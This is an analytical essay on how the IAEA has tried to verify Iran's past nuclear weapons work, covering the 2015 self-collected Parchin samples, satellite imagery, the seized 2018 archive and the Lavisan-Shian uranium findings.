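The screens of November 2024 are better evidence of concealment than the clearing at Mojdeh, because crews can remove rubble without screens. The screens blocked the view from the ground, and the makeshift structure blocked the view from above. Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran was hiding the removal of sensitive equipment. That is plausible, but the equipment may not have been nuclear. An army would also want to hide damaged conventional weapons equipment from the country that had just bombed it.

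Israel's prime minister said that the strike had damaged a component of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no information that nuclear material had ever been in the building. Albright and colleagues pointed out that both statements could be true, because weapons research can be done without nuclear material. The images showed unidentified equipment outside the building before the strike but could not show what it was for.

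Albright and colleagues thought the new cylinder resembled the explosives chambers Iran had built before, but wrote that satellite images alone could not fully establish what it was and that such vessels have many conventional military uses. The resemblance is mainly in shape. The new cylinder is 36 metres long and at least 12 metres wide, which would give it about 13 times the volume of the one allegedly installed at Taleghan 1.

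The concrete covering hid even the facility's shape. In January 2026 the Institute wrote that it could not determine the facility's purpose from the images. The covering may have been meant for protection rather than deception, because concrete and earth shield a building from bombs, and Israel had already destroyed the previous building on this spot. Iran has been fortifying the site more than erasing it. But clearing the ruins and digging new foundations may also have removed traces of tests from before 2004, even if unintentionally.

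### Watching Iran without inspectors

Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA has depended on commercial satellite images for much of what it knows about Iran's nuclear sites. By November 2026 it had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks, not Iran, for disrupting the monitoring. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that inspectors were ready to return and faced no technical obstacle, as Murphy reported for Reuters.

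Satellite images are a good substitute for a visit when inspectors need to know whether a building is still standing. In March 2026, Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant at Khondab, and two days later the IAEA saw severe damage there in a satellite image. But analysts have to know where to look. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Esfahan in June 2025 and later said it had been subjected to military attacks. The IAEA can't check this in satellite images because it doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency had still not been able to inspect the plant by November.

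New construction raises the same problem as the earthworks at Parchin. Grossi said in September 2026 that the IAEA had seen building work at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz where Iran has said it will assemble centrifuges. In late November, i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) described another complex, but said the images did not establish its purpose or a link to the nuclear programme. Analysts can measure how quickly a tunnel entrance is changing, but they have to guess what is behind it from the site's history or other intelligence.

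The most serious uncertainty concerns uranium that inspectors had already measured. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the war began in June 2025. Some of it was in a tunnel complex at Esfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and asked to check the material inside. Iran did not agree. The images can show which days vehicles came to the tunnel, but not whether any left with uranium.

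## The samples that Iranians collected at Parchin in 2015

Satellite images could not show what was left inside the building at Parchin. The IAEA had been asking to enter it for more than three years when it received samples from the site in September 2015, which Iranian staff had collected. Such samples are self-collected evidence, meaning that the inspected party gathers them, regardless of who analyzes them. Their reliability depends on what IAEA staff could see and decide during the sampling, and the agreement that governed this is still secret.

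### The Road-map and the leaked draft

On 14 July 2015, Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The same day, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a separate Road-map meant to settle the agency's questions about past weapons work before the end of the year. Iran had to provide written explanations by 15 August, the two sides had to finish their meetings and technical work by 15 October, and Amano had to give the Board of Governors a final assessment by 15 December.

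The Road-map, which the IAEA reprinted in that assessment, has one sentence on Parchin, saying that the two sides had agreed on "another separate arrangement" about it. Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, wrote that he was legally obliged to keep the arrangement confidential, as he was with hundreds of others. Mark Hibbs, a safeguards specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, and Thomas Shea, who used to work on safeguards at the IAEA, thought he was following the rules, because governments would not open their nuclear programmes to an agency that published what it learned (Hibbs and Shea, 2015, *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*).

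On 19 August the Associated Press described what it said was a draft of the arrangement, then published a transcript, which Fox News carried as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin*. Under this draft, dated 11 July, Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns", along with seven samples from inside one building and others from two points outside the Parchin complex. Iran would do the work with its own "authenticated equipment" and the IAEA's containers and seals, and the agency would "ensure the technical authenticity" of the work. Afterwards the Director General would visit as a guest of the government.

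Opponents of the JCPOA in the US Congress were outraged. Senator Lindsey Graham said the arrangement was like letting inmates run the jail, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The Associated Press added to the confusion by cutting the passages about sampling from its story, restoring them and cutting them again. Its spokesman said the cuts were only to save space, the Washington Examiner reported.

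Rauf, the former IAEA official, thought the draft was a fake and listed 13 terms and practices in it that did not match the agency's own, according to HuffPost's *Former Nuclear Safeguards Official Says Parchin Document Looks Fake*. Even the country's name is wrong in the transcript ("Islamic State of Iran"). The Associated Press replied that it had obtained the draft from one source and checked it with two others who had firsthand knowledge of the final version. Cheryl Rofer, a chemist who had spent 35 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggested in *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong* (2015) that the document was a very early draft or an outline, since a real agreement would contain a detailed sampling plan or refer to one.

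Forgery became hard to believe in September, when Iranians took the samples and Amano then visited with his head of safeguards, as the draft had provided. Washington Examiner's *AP Was Right, Critics Were Wrong, About IAEA Side Deal* had already sided with the news agency in August. By the autumn, Lewis and Rofer (2015) also said in the podcast *Parchin Puzzle* that they did not think the document was fake. They thought it was much too short, and Rofer guessed the final agreement was at least a quarter of an inch thick.

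The IAEA has never confirmed the number of samples. The draft's wording about equipment seems inconsistent with the agency's later statement that it had used its own.

### The twelve elements

Amano and Tero Varjoranta, the head of safeguards, visited the building on 20 September and spoke to reporters in Vienna the next day. Amano, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, said that Iran had "played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples". He vouched for the samples' authenticity and said they came from "places of interest to the Agency". Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, then listed twelve main elements of taking a sample and said that Iran had taken part in one of them.

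| | Element | Varjoranta's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Procedures | Everyone follows the IAEA's detailed written instructions. |
| 2 | Spots | Choosing them is a separate step, and they must satisfy the IAEA. |
| 3 | Equipment | The IAEA specifies it: its own kits, containers, seals, cameras and GPS systems. |
| 4 | Testing | Staff check that components and systems work before using them. |
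| 5 | Risk assessment | The IAEA looks for weak points and does not proceed unless it can remove them. |
| 6 | Peer review | Independent reviewers examine the process. |
| 7 | Training | Each person trains for each step. |
| 8 | Chain of custody | After any interruption, the process has to start again. |
| 9 | Swiping | It takes place under "redundant continuous surveillance". |
| 10 | Transport | The samples go to the IAEA; those from Parchin were already in Vienna. |
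| 11 | Analysis | It takes several weeks. |
| 12 | Reporting | The IAEA reports the results. |

Most of the list describes how the agency generally works, but together with the other statements it gives a fair idea of what happened at Parchin. The two sides agreed on the sampling spots beforehand. Iranian staff, presumably trained for the task, wiped those spots with cloths from IAEA kits. Video and still cameras recorded them and a GPS system tracked the sampling, according to the Associated Press's account of the press conference in the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency*. The IAEA took custody of the sealed samples and brought them to Vienna. All this happened within a few days. The IAEA reported that the observation and sampling at Parchin were complete on 20 September, the day of the visit.

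"One of twelve" is a poor measure of how much depended on Iran. Testing the cameras and wiping the wall each count as one element, but the wiping determines what the laboratory can analyze. Varjoranta also did not mean that Iran had no influence on the other eleven. The Associated Press reported that he described the choice of spots as subject to the IAEA's agreement, which suggests the two sides negotiated over it.

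Varjoranta also said that the agency had "cooperated in this manner" with more than 40 states. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because he had just been speaking of states that "participate in certain verification activities", which might mean anything from operating a crane to taking a swipe sample. He did not say how many of those states had taken their own environmental samples, or whether any had done so at a place where the IAEA suspected secret weapons work.

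### Where the inspectors were

Iran's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said on 21 September that "only" Iranian experts had taken the samples, with no inspectors present, according to Tasnim's *Parchin Samples Taken without IAEA Inspectors' Presence*. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told an Iranian news agency that Iran had let no inspector into the site to take samples "or supervise our sampling", as *Iran reiterates IAEA not involved in Parchin sampling* reported.

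Ten days earlier, however, Western diplomats had told Reuters that they expected mixed teams of Iranians and inspectors, with cameras recording the work. One said, "The IAEA will be present when the Iranians take the samples". Another called the arrangement a compromise that would let Iran save face.

Amano and Varjoranta did not contradict Iran about this. They spoke of monitoring and surveillance, which cameras can provide, and neither said that an inspector had been in the room. In his written report to the Board, which the United Nations circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015), Amano wrote that his visit on 20 September was the agency's first to the location and that the sampling had taken place in the days immediately before. If both statements are accurate, no inspector was there when the Iranians took the samples. Olli Heinonen,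 who had once held Varjoranta's job, later wrote that the agency had "observed remotely".

Najafi's denial of any supervision is harder to reconcile with Amano's statement that the work was done "under our responsibility and monitoring". Najafi may have been denying only on-site supervision. Lewis pointed out that Iranian officials were trying hard to play down the IAEA's access for their audience at home, and suspected that this was why the agency said so little. Iran's description of Amano's visit supports Lewis. Kamalvandi called the visit a formality and said Amano was shown, among other things, repairs to an access road damaged by a landslide.

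Nobody outside the two parties knows how the monitoring worked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* describes two possibilities. Inspectors elsewhere might have watched a live video feed, or Iranians might have filmed the building, handed over the files, and then filmed themselves taking samples from spots the inspectors picked. The leaked draft lists photographs and videos before samples, which fits the second version slightly better but doesn't rule out a live feed.

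### What inspectors can secure from a distance

Rofer explained in August 2015 how inspectors might supervise a team they could not accompany. Staff from both sides buy sealed memory cards together, along with a small, unusual object such as a toy. They load the cards into the cameras in front of each other and seal the cameras. The inspectors then wait as close as the state allows while its technicians go in. The toy must appear in every picture, and the cameras may send live video and GPS positions to the inspectors. When the technicians return, the inspectors check the seals and both sides review the footage.

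This was her illustration, not a description of what the IAEA did. The toy and the new memory cards show that the pictures are not old. GPS readings show that the team is at the right site, but they are unreliable inside a building, so continuous video has to show where the team goes from there. The seals and paperwork show that the bag in Vienna is the one that left the room. If inspectors have prepared all this well, they can be nearly as sure of what a sample is, where it was taken and who has held it as if they had carried the cloth themselves.

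An inspector who walks into a refitted room may notice an old pipe bracket, a joint in the floor or a patch of paint in a different shade, and ask for a swipe there. Inspectors who are not in the room cannot so easily change their minds about where to sample. Hibbs and Shea assumed that inspectors would adapt in something like this way, and wrote that if surfaces had been modified, inspectors should ask for the new ones to be removed so that they could sample what was underneath. Rofer thought that paint chips or cores drilled from a wall might reveal more than swipes. Both suggestions depend on someone recognising which surfaces are new.

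A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a room has 100 places to wipe, and detectable dust survives in three of them. Seven samples, the number in the leaked draft, would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of the three if the places were chosen at random. Twenty samples would have about a 49% chance. An inspector who recognised one of the three as a spot the decorators missed would need only one sample.

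Live video would preserve much of that advantage if the inspectors could direct the camera and had the right to add sampling locations. With recorded video, they could choose only from what someone else had filmed. So the missing details about Parchin, such as whether the video was live and whether the seven samples were a fixed limit, matter more than who collected the samples.

Amano and Varjoranta entered the building only after the Iranians had taken the samples. They noticed the odd floor and a ventilation system that looked incomplete, either of which might have helped an inspector decide where to wipe. The IAEA may have already seen both on video and had them sampled. It has not published the list of sampled spots or reported taking any more samples after the visit.

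If the draft was right about the places, the sampling also left out the ground around the building, where Iran had moved so much earth. Critics of the allegation would not have objected. Arms Control Law's *Paving, Penetrators and the Parchin Probe* (2013) had argued that the paving there was no obstacle, because inspectors looking for traces of uranium would normally sample inside buildings. That view is reasonable, but it means relying heavily on samples from one refurbished interior.

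### The dispute over samples taken by the inspected state

Several experienced people defended the arrangement before it took place. Most of them were defending something other than what Iran says happened.

Rauf wrote in August 2015 that it would be "unusual but by no means technically compromising" for Iranians to take the swipes, as long as they used IAEA kits in the physical presence and direct line of sight of inspectors. He saw an advantage in having Iranians do it, since inspectors might bring in traces of uranium from a previous job. He also suggested leaving one sealed bag at the IAEA's office in Iran in case of a later dispute. But he said in HuffPost's *Potentially Deal-Shattering Report About Iran Inspections Has Some Issues* that the IAEA would never accept a technician who "disappears in a room" and comes back with a bag of samples. In the same article, Kelsey Davenport of the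 Arms Control Association imagined inspectors at the site pointing to what they wanted sampled.

Hibbs and Shea also expected "close observation by IAEA inspectors", who would identify the spots themselves, though they said they did not know the precise terms. They expected each side to analyse its own set of samples, with a third set kept under joint seal. Iran could then check that nobody had planted evidence or altered the samples after they left. This is a good argument for giving the inspected state a share of the samples, but the state could receive that share even if inspectors did the wiping.

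Rofer was the only one of these defenders to explain how the sampling could be done without inspectors in the room. If the IAEA designs the plan and controls the chain of custody, she wrote, "it doesn't matter whose hands take the samples". Her argument therefore holds even on Iran's account of the sampling, while those of Rauf and of Hibbs and Shea do not directly apply to it. Rauf, Hibbs and Shea might have accepted video monitoring, since it is much better than leaving a technician unobserved, but they had not said so in August.

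Lewis and Rofer compared the arrangement with practices elsewhere. Operators of hot cells, the shielded rooms in which people handle highly radioactive material by remote control, take samples for the IAEA, and Brazilians photograph the piping of their own centrifuges out of the inspectors' view, yet nobody says that either group inspects itself. Lewis also reported that the US energy secretary had apparently asked four specialists from the national laboratories to look for weaknesses in the IAEA's plan, and that they had approved it. If so, their approval is probably the best evidence for the arrangement, because they knew the details that everyone else was guessing at, but outsiders cannot examine their reasoning.

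Heinonen told the Associated Press that he knew of no other case in which the IAEA had let a country under investigation for possible weapons work collect its own environmental samples. His objection weakens the comparisons with Brazil and with hot cells. At a declared plant, inspectors already know what the equipment is for and can check a sample against years of records. They had no such records at Parchin, and the sampling was one of their few independent checks on Iran's account, which they had reason to doubt.

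In a December 2015 memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, Heinonen wrote that the procedure differed significantly from the agency's practice elsewhere, including at other military sites in Iran. He called it a "poor precedent" and wanted inspectors to do any future sampling themselves, on site (*Next Steps in the Implementation of the JCPOA*, 2015). The Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran* objected to the small number of samples and the remote monitoring. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the IAEA had negotiated inadequate rules under political pressure, and that these rules had made it harder for the agency to return.

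Lewis replied that the critics would have accused the IAEA of a whitewash even if its own inspectors had taken every sample. That may well be true of some politicians, but it doesn't answer Heinonen, who had run such inspections and was asking for a specific change. Lewis had a better point when he complained that nobody could tell him what the IAEA would learn from access to an empty, cleaned building. If it would learn very little, the sampling method mattered less than either side claimed.

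The fear about precedent has not come true so far. IAEA inspectors took environmental samples themselves when Iran let them into Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan in 2019 and 2020. By then Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which gave the agency a stronger claim to do its own sampling than it had in 2015.

### How chemical weapons inspectors handle the same problem

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the inspected side normally takes the samples. Part II of the treaty's Verification Annex contains the general rules for inspections. Under paragraph 52, representatives of the state or of the facility take samples "at the request of the inspection team in the presence of inspectors". The team may take samples itself only if the representatives have agreed in advance. Special rules for particular kinds of inspection, in later parts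 of the annex, override the general ones where they differ.

The United States has written the rule into its regulations. The owner or operator of an American plant must provide a sample if inspectors ask for one, and can do so by taking it in front of them and giving it to the leader of the US host team, who passes it on (Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples*). A government that lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants has reasons to want this, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the inspectors away from dangerous equipment.

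| | Chemical Weapons Convention, general rules | Parchin, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the sample | The host, unless it agrees otherwise | Iranian staff |
| Where the inspectors are | Present | Apparently not at the location |
| Who chooses what to examine | The inspectors | Spots agreed beforehand; the IAEA says they met its needs |
| Photographs | The host takes them on request; inspectors can have them retaken | Video and still cameras; the terms are secret |
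| Who analyses the sample | Inspectors on site where possible; otherwise at least two designated laboratories | The IAEA, after transport to Vienna |
| Whether the host keeps a share | It has the right to | Not public |

The convention supports Rofer on the question of who may collect a sample. Its negotiators evidently did not think a sample was worthless just because a plant employee had collected it. But they also gave inspectors "unimpeded access" to the inspection site and the right to choose the items they inspect. Similarly, the host takes the photographs, but the inspectors decide on the spot whether each one shows what they asked for.

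At Parchin, Iranians collected the samples without inspectors there to control the process. Inspectors may have had some of that control through a video link, but the public record doesn't show it.

### Two particles and no explosives

The IAEA published the results on 2 December 2015. Iran had told the agency that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories did not find the explosive compounds or precursors that long-term storage would have left behind. The agency concluded that the samples and the satellite images together did not support Iran's account.

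The absence of explosive residues in the samples is weaker evidence against Iran than it looks, because Iran's refurbishment could have removed the residues of an innocent chemical store as well as those of a weapons test. Rofer had expected all the suspected experiments to leave explosive residues too, mainly inside the chamber, although swipes from the building might also have picked some up. The result therefore counts against Iran's account only to the extent that such residues would have survived the refurbishment, and the IAEA did not say how likely it thought that was.

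According to a footnote, analysts found two particles of natural uranium whose composition and shape suggested chemical processing. The agency judged that so few particles were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material".

Two particles can reach a cloth in many ways. Inspectors probably didn't bring these in, since they apparently weren't there. But Iran said that its own nuclear experts had taken the samples, and someone who had worked at a uranium conversion plant could have carried in particles of this kind. The laboratories' results are also supposed to match, but if the IAEA split these samples among three or four laboratories, at least one must have found no particles, because there were only two.

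The uranium particles are a little more interesting because Iranians collected the samples themselves. A state has no motive to add uranium to its own samples, so any doubts about the procedure mainly concern what it might have missed.

Heinonen's main complaint in FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) was that none of the IAEA's reports mentioned asking Iran for an explanation or taking more samples, which he described as the normal response to an inconclusive result. A second round of sampling could have been useful. If the procedure picks up two such particles on average, and each arrives independently, a repeat would find none about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. Finding ten would have been hard to attribute to chance or contamination from clothing.

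He also asked where the rest of the uranium was, if Iran had used some at Parchin. The agency's December assessment contained a partial answer. In 2011 inspectors had found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms in the records of natural uranium metal at an Iranian research laboratory. Three years later the IAEA found this to be within normal measurement uncertainty. It judged that any nuclear material the Amad Plan had used would also have been too little to show up in the accounts. A few kilograms of the metal would be ample for the kind of test suspected at Parchin, so the accounts could not rule one out.

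American officials attached more significance to the particles than the IAEA did. *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016), published in the Wall Street Journal in June 2016, reported that the Obama administration considered them consistent with other evidence of past weapons work at the site. Current and former officials said their working assumption was that the uranium came from that work. One senior official added that the two particles "by themselves don't definitively prove anything" (quoted in HotAir, *U.S. says uranium discovery at Iranian plant last year points to prior weapons work*, 2016). The finding did not change US intelligence's view that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003.

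The officials could say more than the IAEA did in its footnote because they were adding the particles to a case they already believed. Two particles would hardly persuade someone who found that case weak. Butt had written before the sampling that the intelligence about Parchin was "not very solid". Rofer thought there was a real circumstantial case for the chamber, but she had also warned beforehand that natural uranium "might not tell you anything at all". She thought that depleted or enriched uranium would be more informative, and that only documents and interviews with scientists could solve the puzzle.

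MERIP's *Iran and the IAEA at Parchin* (2013) identified another difficulty two years before the sampling. If inspectors found nothing, Iran would have to disprove the suspicion that it had used the advance notice to hide the evidence. Iraq had been in the same position in the 1990s. Even an innocent state could face this problem, but Iran made its own position much worse by rebuilding the site while the IAEA waited for access.

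Contrary to Butt, Albright and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the results suggested there had been undeclared uranium at the site, which could violate Iran's safeguards agreement. The Iranian archive that Israel seized in 2018 made their reading more plausible, because it included a report of contamination from a test in the chamber. FDD (2019) linked the particles to the processed uranium at Turquzabad and noted that Iran had still not explained them. Nobody has shown that the particles at the two sites came from the same source.

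### The Board closes the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board of Governors voted unanimously to end its investigation into Iran's past weapons work, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*. The Board did so even though Amano had just told it that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that some work had continued later. He had also reported that this work never went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. Najafi welcomed the finding that Iran had not diverted nuclear material but disagreed with other findings, saying the studies had been for civilian or conventional military purposes.

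In its resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the IAEA Board noted that the two sides had carried out all the Road-map activities on schedule, and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It did not declare that Iran had answered the questions. The Road-map had committed Iran to provide explanations, attend meetings and allow the Parchin arrangement to go ahead, which it did. Nothing in the text made closing the file depend on whether the explanations were true.

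Heinonen had argued a week before the vote that the file "simply cannot be closed" without more cooperation. He wanted the Board to demand a complete declaration of Iran's past nuclear activities and direct access to people and sites. The governments that had negotiated the JCPOA had a strong reason to refuse, because they had to get past the final assessment before the deal could start. Many of them also cared more about limiting Iran's future programme than about getting a confession. Lewis and Rofer likewise argued that whatever Iran had done at Parchin before 2003 was a poor guide to what it might do next.

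The Board also affirmed that the IAEA's monitoring of Iran's commitments under the JCPOA set no precedent for the agency's standard practices. That clause may not cover Parchin, because the sampling there took place under the Road-map and before the JCPOA took effect.

The IAEA could still have asked to return to the building after the Board closed the item. It still had a duty to check for undeclared uranium, and in the resolution that closed the item, the Board reaffirmed that Iran must cooperate fully, including by providing access. Iranian officials said there would be no second visit. In October 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security found no sign in the IAEA's reports that inspectors had been back to Parchin since the item was closed.

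## Documents, intelligence and witnesses

When the Amad Plan stopped in late 2003, the people who ran it reportedly kept a full record of their work but cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces, which could also have been evidence of it. The IAEA had received this information before November 2011 and did not present it as its own finding.

Cleaning a room does not erase a foreign supplier's sales records, a retired technician's memory or a report about what happened there. Inspectors can learn from such evidence who did the work and why, which they cannot learn from a uranium particle. But they usually depend on someone else to provide it, and that person or government may have an interest in what the inspectors conclude.

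### Why keep records that could expose the work

An organisation can buy another steel chamber, but it must repeat an experiment to recover lost results. Later staff can also use written reports to avoid trying designs that have already failed. According to information in the 2015 assessment, Fakhrizadeh later set up a successor organisation, which would have had a use for Amad's papers. The Jerusalem Post (2025) argued that Iran had kept such careful records that it could still use its progress from 20 years earlier in a sudden push for a weapon.

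Keeping the records does not prove that Iran meant to resume the work. Ministries file things out of habit, and officials who have spent public money may want to show what they spent it on. Whatever the motive, the names, dates, measurements and photographs that make an archive useful to a successor also make it damaging if an adversary obtains it.

### Evidence in other people's hands

Other countries held some records that Iran could not destroy. In 1991 Iran imported natural uranium without reporting it. The supplier country confirmed the transfers only after repeated enquiries, according to the IAEA (2003), and Iran acknowledged them only after that. The uranium included 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, and Iran said it had turned most of this into metal at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The metal made there later became central to the case about Lavisan-Shian.

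Purchase records are often harder to interpret. The IAEA had information that Iran bought equipment through companies with no direct link to its atomic energy organisation or defence ministry, which disguised the final user. An enquiry about an item also seldom shows what it was wanted for. In 2015 Iran confirmed that it had enquired about a particular high-speed camera, but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought it.

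Witnesses can correctly identify a site but be wrong about what happened there. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of what an Iranian exile group revealed about nuclear facilities in August 2002 later proved accurate. The following year, the group said Lavisan-Shian was a biological weapons centre, but nuclear inspectors became interested in it for other reasons.

Iran also controls which of its scientists inspectors may meet, and some can no longer be questioned. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired its confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections. Officials who know the questions beforehand can agree on what to say, so consistency is weaker evidence that their answers are true.

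### The archive that Israel took in 2018

In early 2018, Israeli agents removed part of an archive on Iran's nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Netanyahu announced the operation on 30 April. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) puts the haul at about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the archive.

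According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, the Israeli team believed its sample was representative because many of the documents gave an overview of the whole programme. Nobody outside Iran can check this without the four-fifths of the papers that the team left behind. Those papers might show, for example, that a planned experiment never took place.

Arnold, Bunn and four colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Tel Aviv in January 2019 at the Israeli government's invitation. They examined samples of the material and received briefings, so they depended on their hosts to choose the documents. In a later journal version, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2021) concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to manufacture nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. They also found that the programme had made more technical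 progress than outsiders had thought, with help from many foreign scientists.

The Harvard group thought the archive left open what plan, if any, Iran had for nuclear weapons after the 2003 halt. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA has all the material Israel took. If the documents were genuine, Iran had used uranium at places it had never declared, and inspectors had to answer the narrower question of where that uranium was now.

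### How the IAEA reached its conclusion about Lavisan-Shian

In 2015, eleven years after soil samples from Lavisan-Shian came back negative, the IAEA had only thin evidence that Iran had made neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency judged one of its indicators "weaker than previously considered", and Iran said it had done no practical or theoretical work on sources driven by explosives.

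In the summer of 2019, after re-evaluating its information, the IAEA asked Iran about a disc of natural uranium metal that might have been in the country in 2002 and 2003. It wanted to know where the disc had come from and where the material was now. According to the IAEA's June 2020 report, the agency did not name the location to Iran until a meeting on 16 May 2020. The report left the name out, but *Iran Defies the IAEA* (2020), an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, soon identified the place as Lavisan-Shian.

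The archive probably provided the lead, though perhaps not the location. In May 2019, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Neutron Source* discussed slides from the archive about making these devices but noted that the manufacturing site was unknown, so the IAEA must have learned the location from other documents in the archive or from another source. Five days after the May 2020 meeting, the IAEA sent Iran more information to support its questions about the three sites. Some of it came from open sources, and some had been provided by Iran itself in 2003.

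The agency also re-examined Iran's uranium accounts. In March 2022, inspectors checked 302.7 kilograms of declared uranium, consisting of metal and solid waste from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, as Iran dissolved it. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In 2014 the agency had attributed a possible shortfall at the laboratory to measurement uncertainty, but in May 2024 it told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing amount, according to the IAEA's February 2025 report.

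Iran objects that the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A seal is good evidence that nobody removed uranium after that date, but it does not show that the declared amount was correct. If Iran had overstated the uranium in the waste, the accounts could have balanced while some of the metal was elsewhere.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), published on 31 May, combined these lines of evidence. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency concluded that Iran drilled and processed natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian at least twice in 2003 to produce neutron sources for testing. It traced the metal to about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium from the laboratory. It could not determine whether that uranium was still missing, had been used up or had been mixed with declared material.

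The IAEA gave dates for two tests of the devices, 15 February and 3 July 2003, but no location, The Jerusalem Post reported. The first may be the February 2003 test in the Parchin chamber described in a safety report from the archive. But if the IAEA also took its date from the archive, the match is not independent confirmation.

The parts of the conclusion have different kinds of support. The second column of the table is partly inference, because the IAEA has not published its underlying documents.

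| Part of the conclusion | Main basis | Support from outside the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had uranium metal missing from its accounts | Material balance at the laboratory | Measurements of the dissolved waste and metal; Iran's admission that it had made metal there |
| People drilled and processed some of it at Lavisan-Shian | Probably documents from the archive | No physical trace from the site |
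| They used it to make neutron sources | Probably documents from the archive | No physical trace from the site |
| The work was connected with Marivan | A neutron detector housing identical to one used in a test there on 15 April 2003 | Uncertain; Iran disputes photographs of the alleged detectors |

The accounts therefore make it more believable that a disc existed, but they do not place it at Lavisan-Shian. That part of the conclusion depends on the documents, so their authenticity matters more there than at sites where inspectors found particles.

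### Iran's reply

Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA of relying on "forged documents" from Israel. *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), a blog post by a long-standing member of the agency's safeguards staff, reproduces their statement. In a longer note that the IAEA circulated on 3 June 2025, Iran said the main assessments came "entirely" from Israeli claims and called the photographs of neutron detectors at Marivan highly questionable.

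Some of Iran's other objections are weak. Iran wrote that the agency had raised the uranium metal and the neutron sources "for the first time" in the May report, but the agency had asked about the metal disc in 2019 and sent Iran a technical assessment of it in January 2022. Iran may be right about the neutron sources, since the published summary of the 2022 assessment mentions only metal flakes and chemical processing.

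Iran said that the IAEA had closed the Lavisan-Shian case in 2004. However, in the November 2004 report that Iran cites, the agency said it could not verify what work had taken place there. Iran now says that the site was demolished because the city took the land to build an expressway, and that Iran gave the agency the legal documents at the time. By 2012 the land was a park. The city might have changed its plans or used only part of the site for a road, but Iran could help its case by publishing the documents.

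Iran's stronger argument is about evidence. In its *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020), Iran's Permanent Mission complained that the IAEA had shown Iran "only copies of papers" that were neither authentic nor available from open sources. It argued that a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty should not be able to use the treaty's inspection system against a member. It also feared an "endless process" of answering thousands of pages of fabricated allegations.

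An accused state needs some protection against forged documents. Copies are harder to authenticate than originals because nobody can test the paper or ink, and a hostile government could slip a few forged pages in among thousands of genuine ones. But if the IAEA could use only public information, it could hardly ever ask about a site that a state had kept secret. A better safeguard is to treat a document as a reason to investigate and to require other evidence before reaching a conclusion.

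In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*, Kelsey Davenport rejected Iran's claim that the 2015 closure had settled these questions. She wrote that the IAEA's mandate includes accounting for nuclear material regardless of its past use, and that Iran could account for its material without confessing to a weapons programme. She also stressed that the agency had found no credible sign of a current one.

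### The warning from Iraq

The best-known reason for caution about intelligence is that American and British agencies were wrong about Iraq in 2002 and 2003. American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors worked in Iraq until 17 March 2003, just before the invasion, and the IAEA wrote in its safeguards statement for 2003 that they had found no "evidence or plausible indication" of a revival by then. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no revived programme either.

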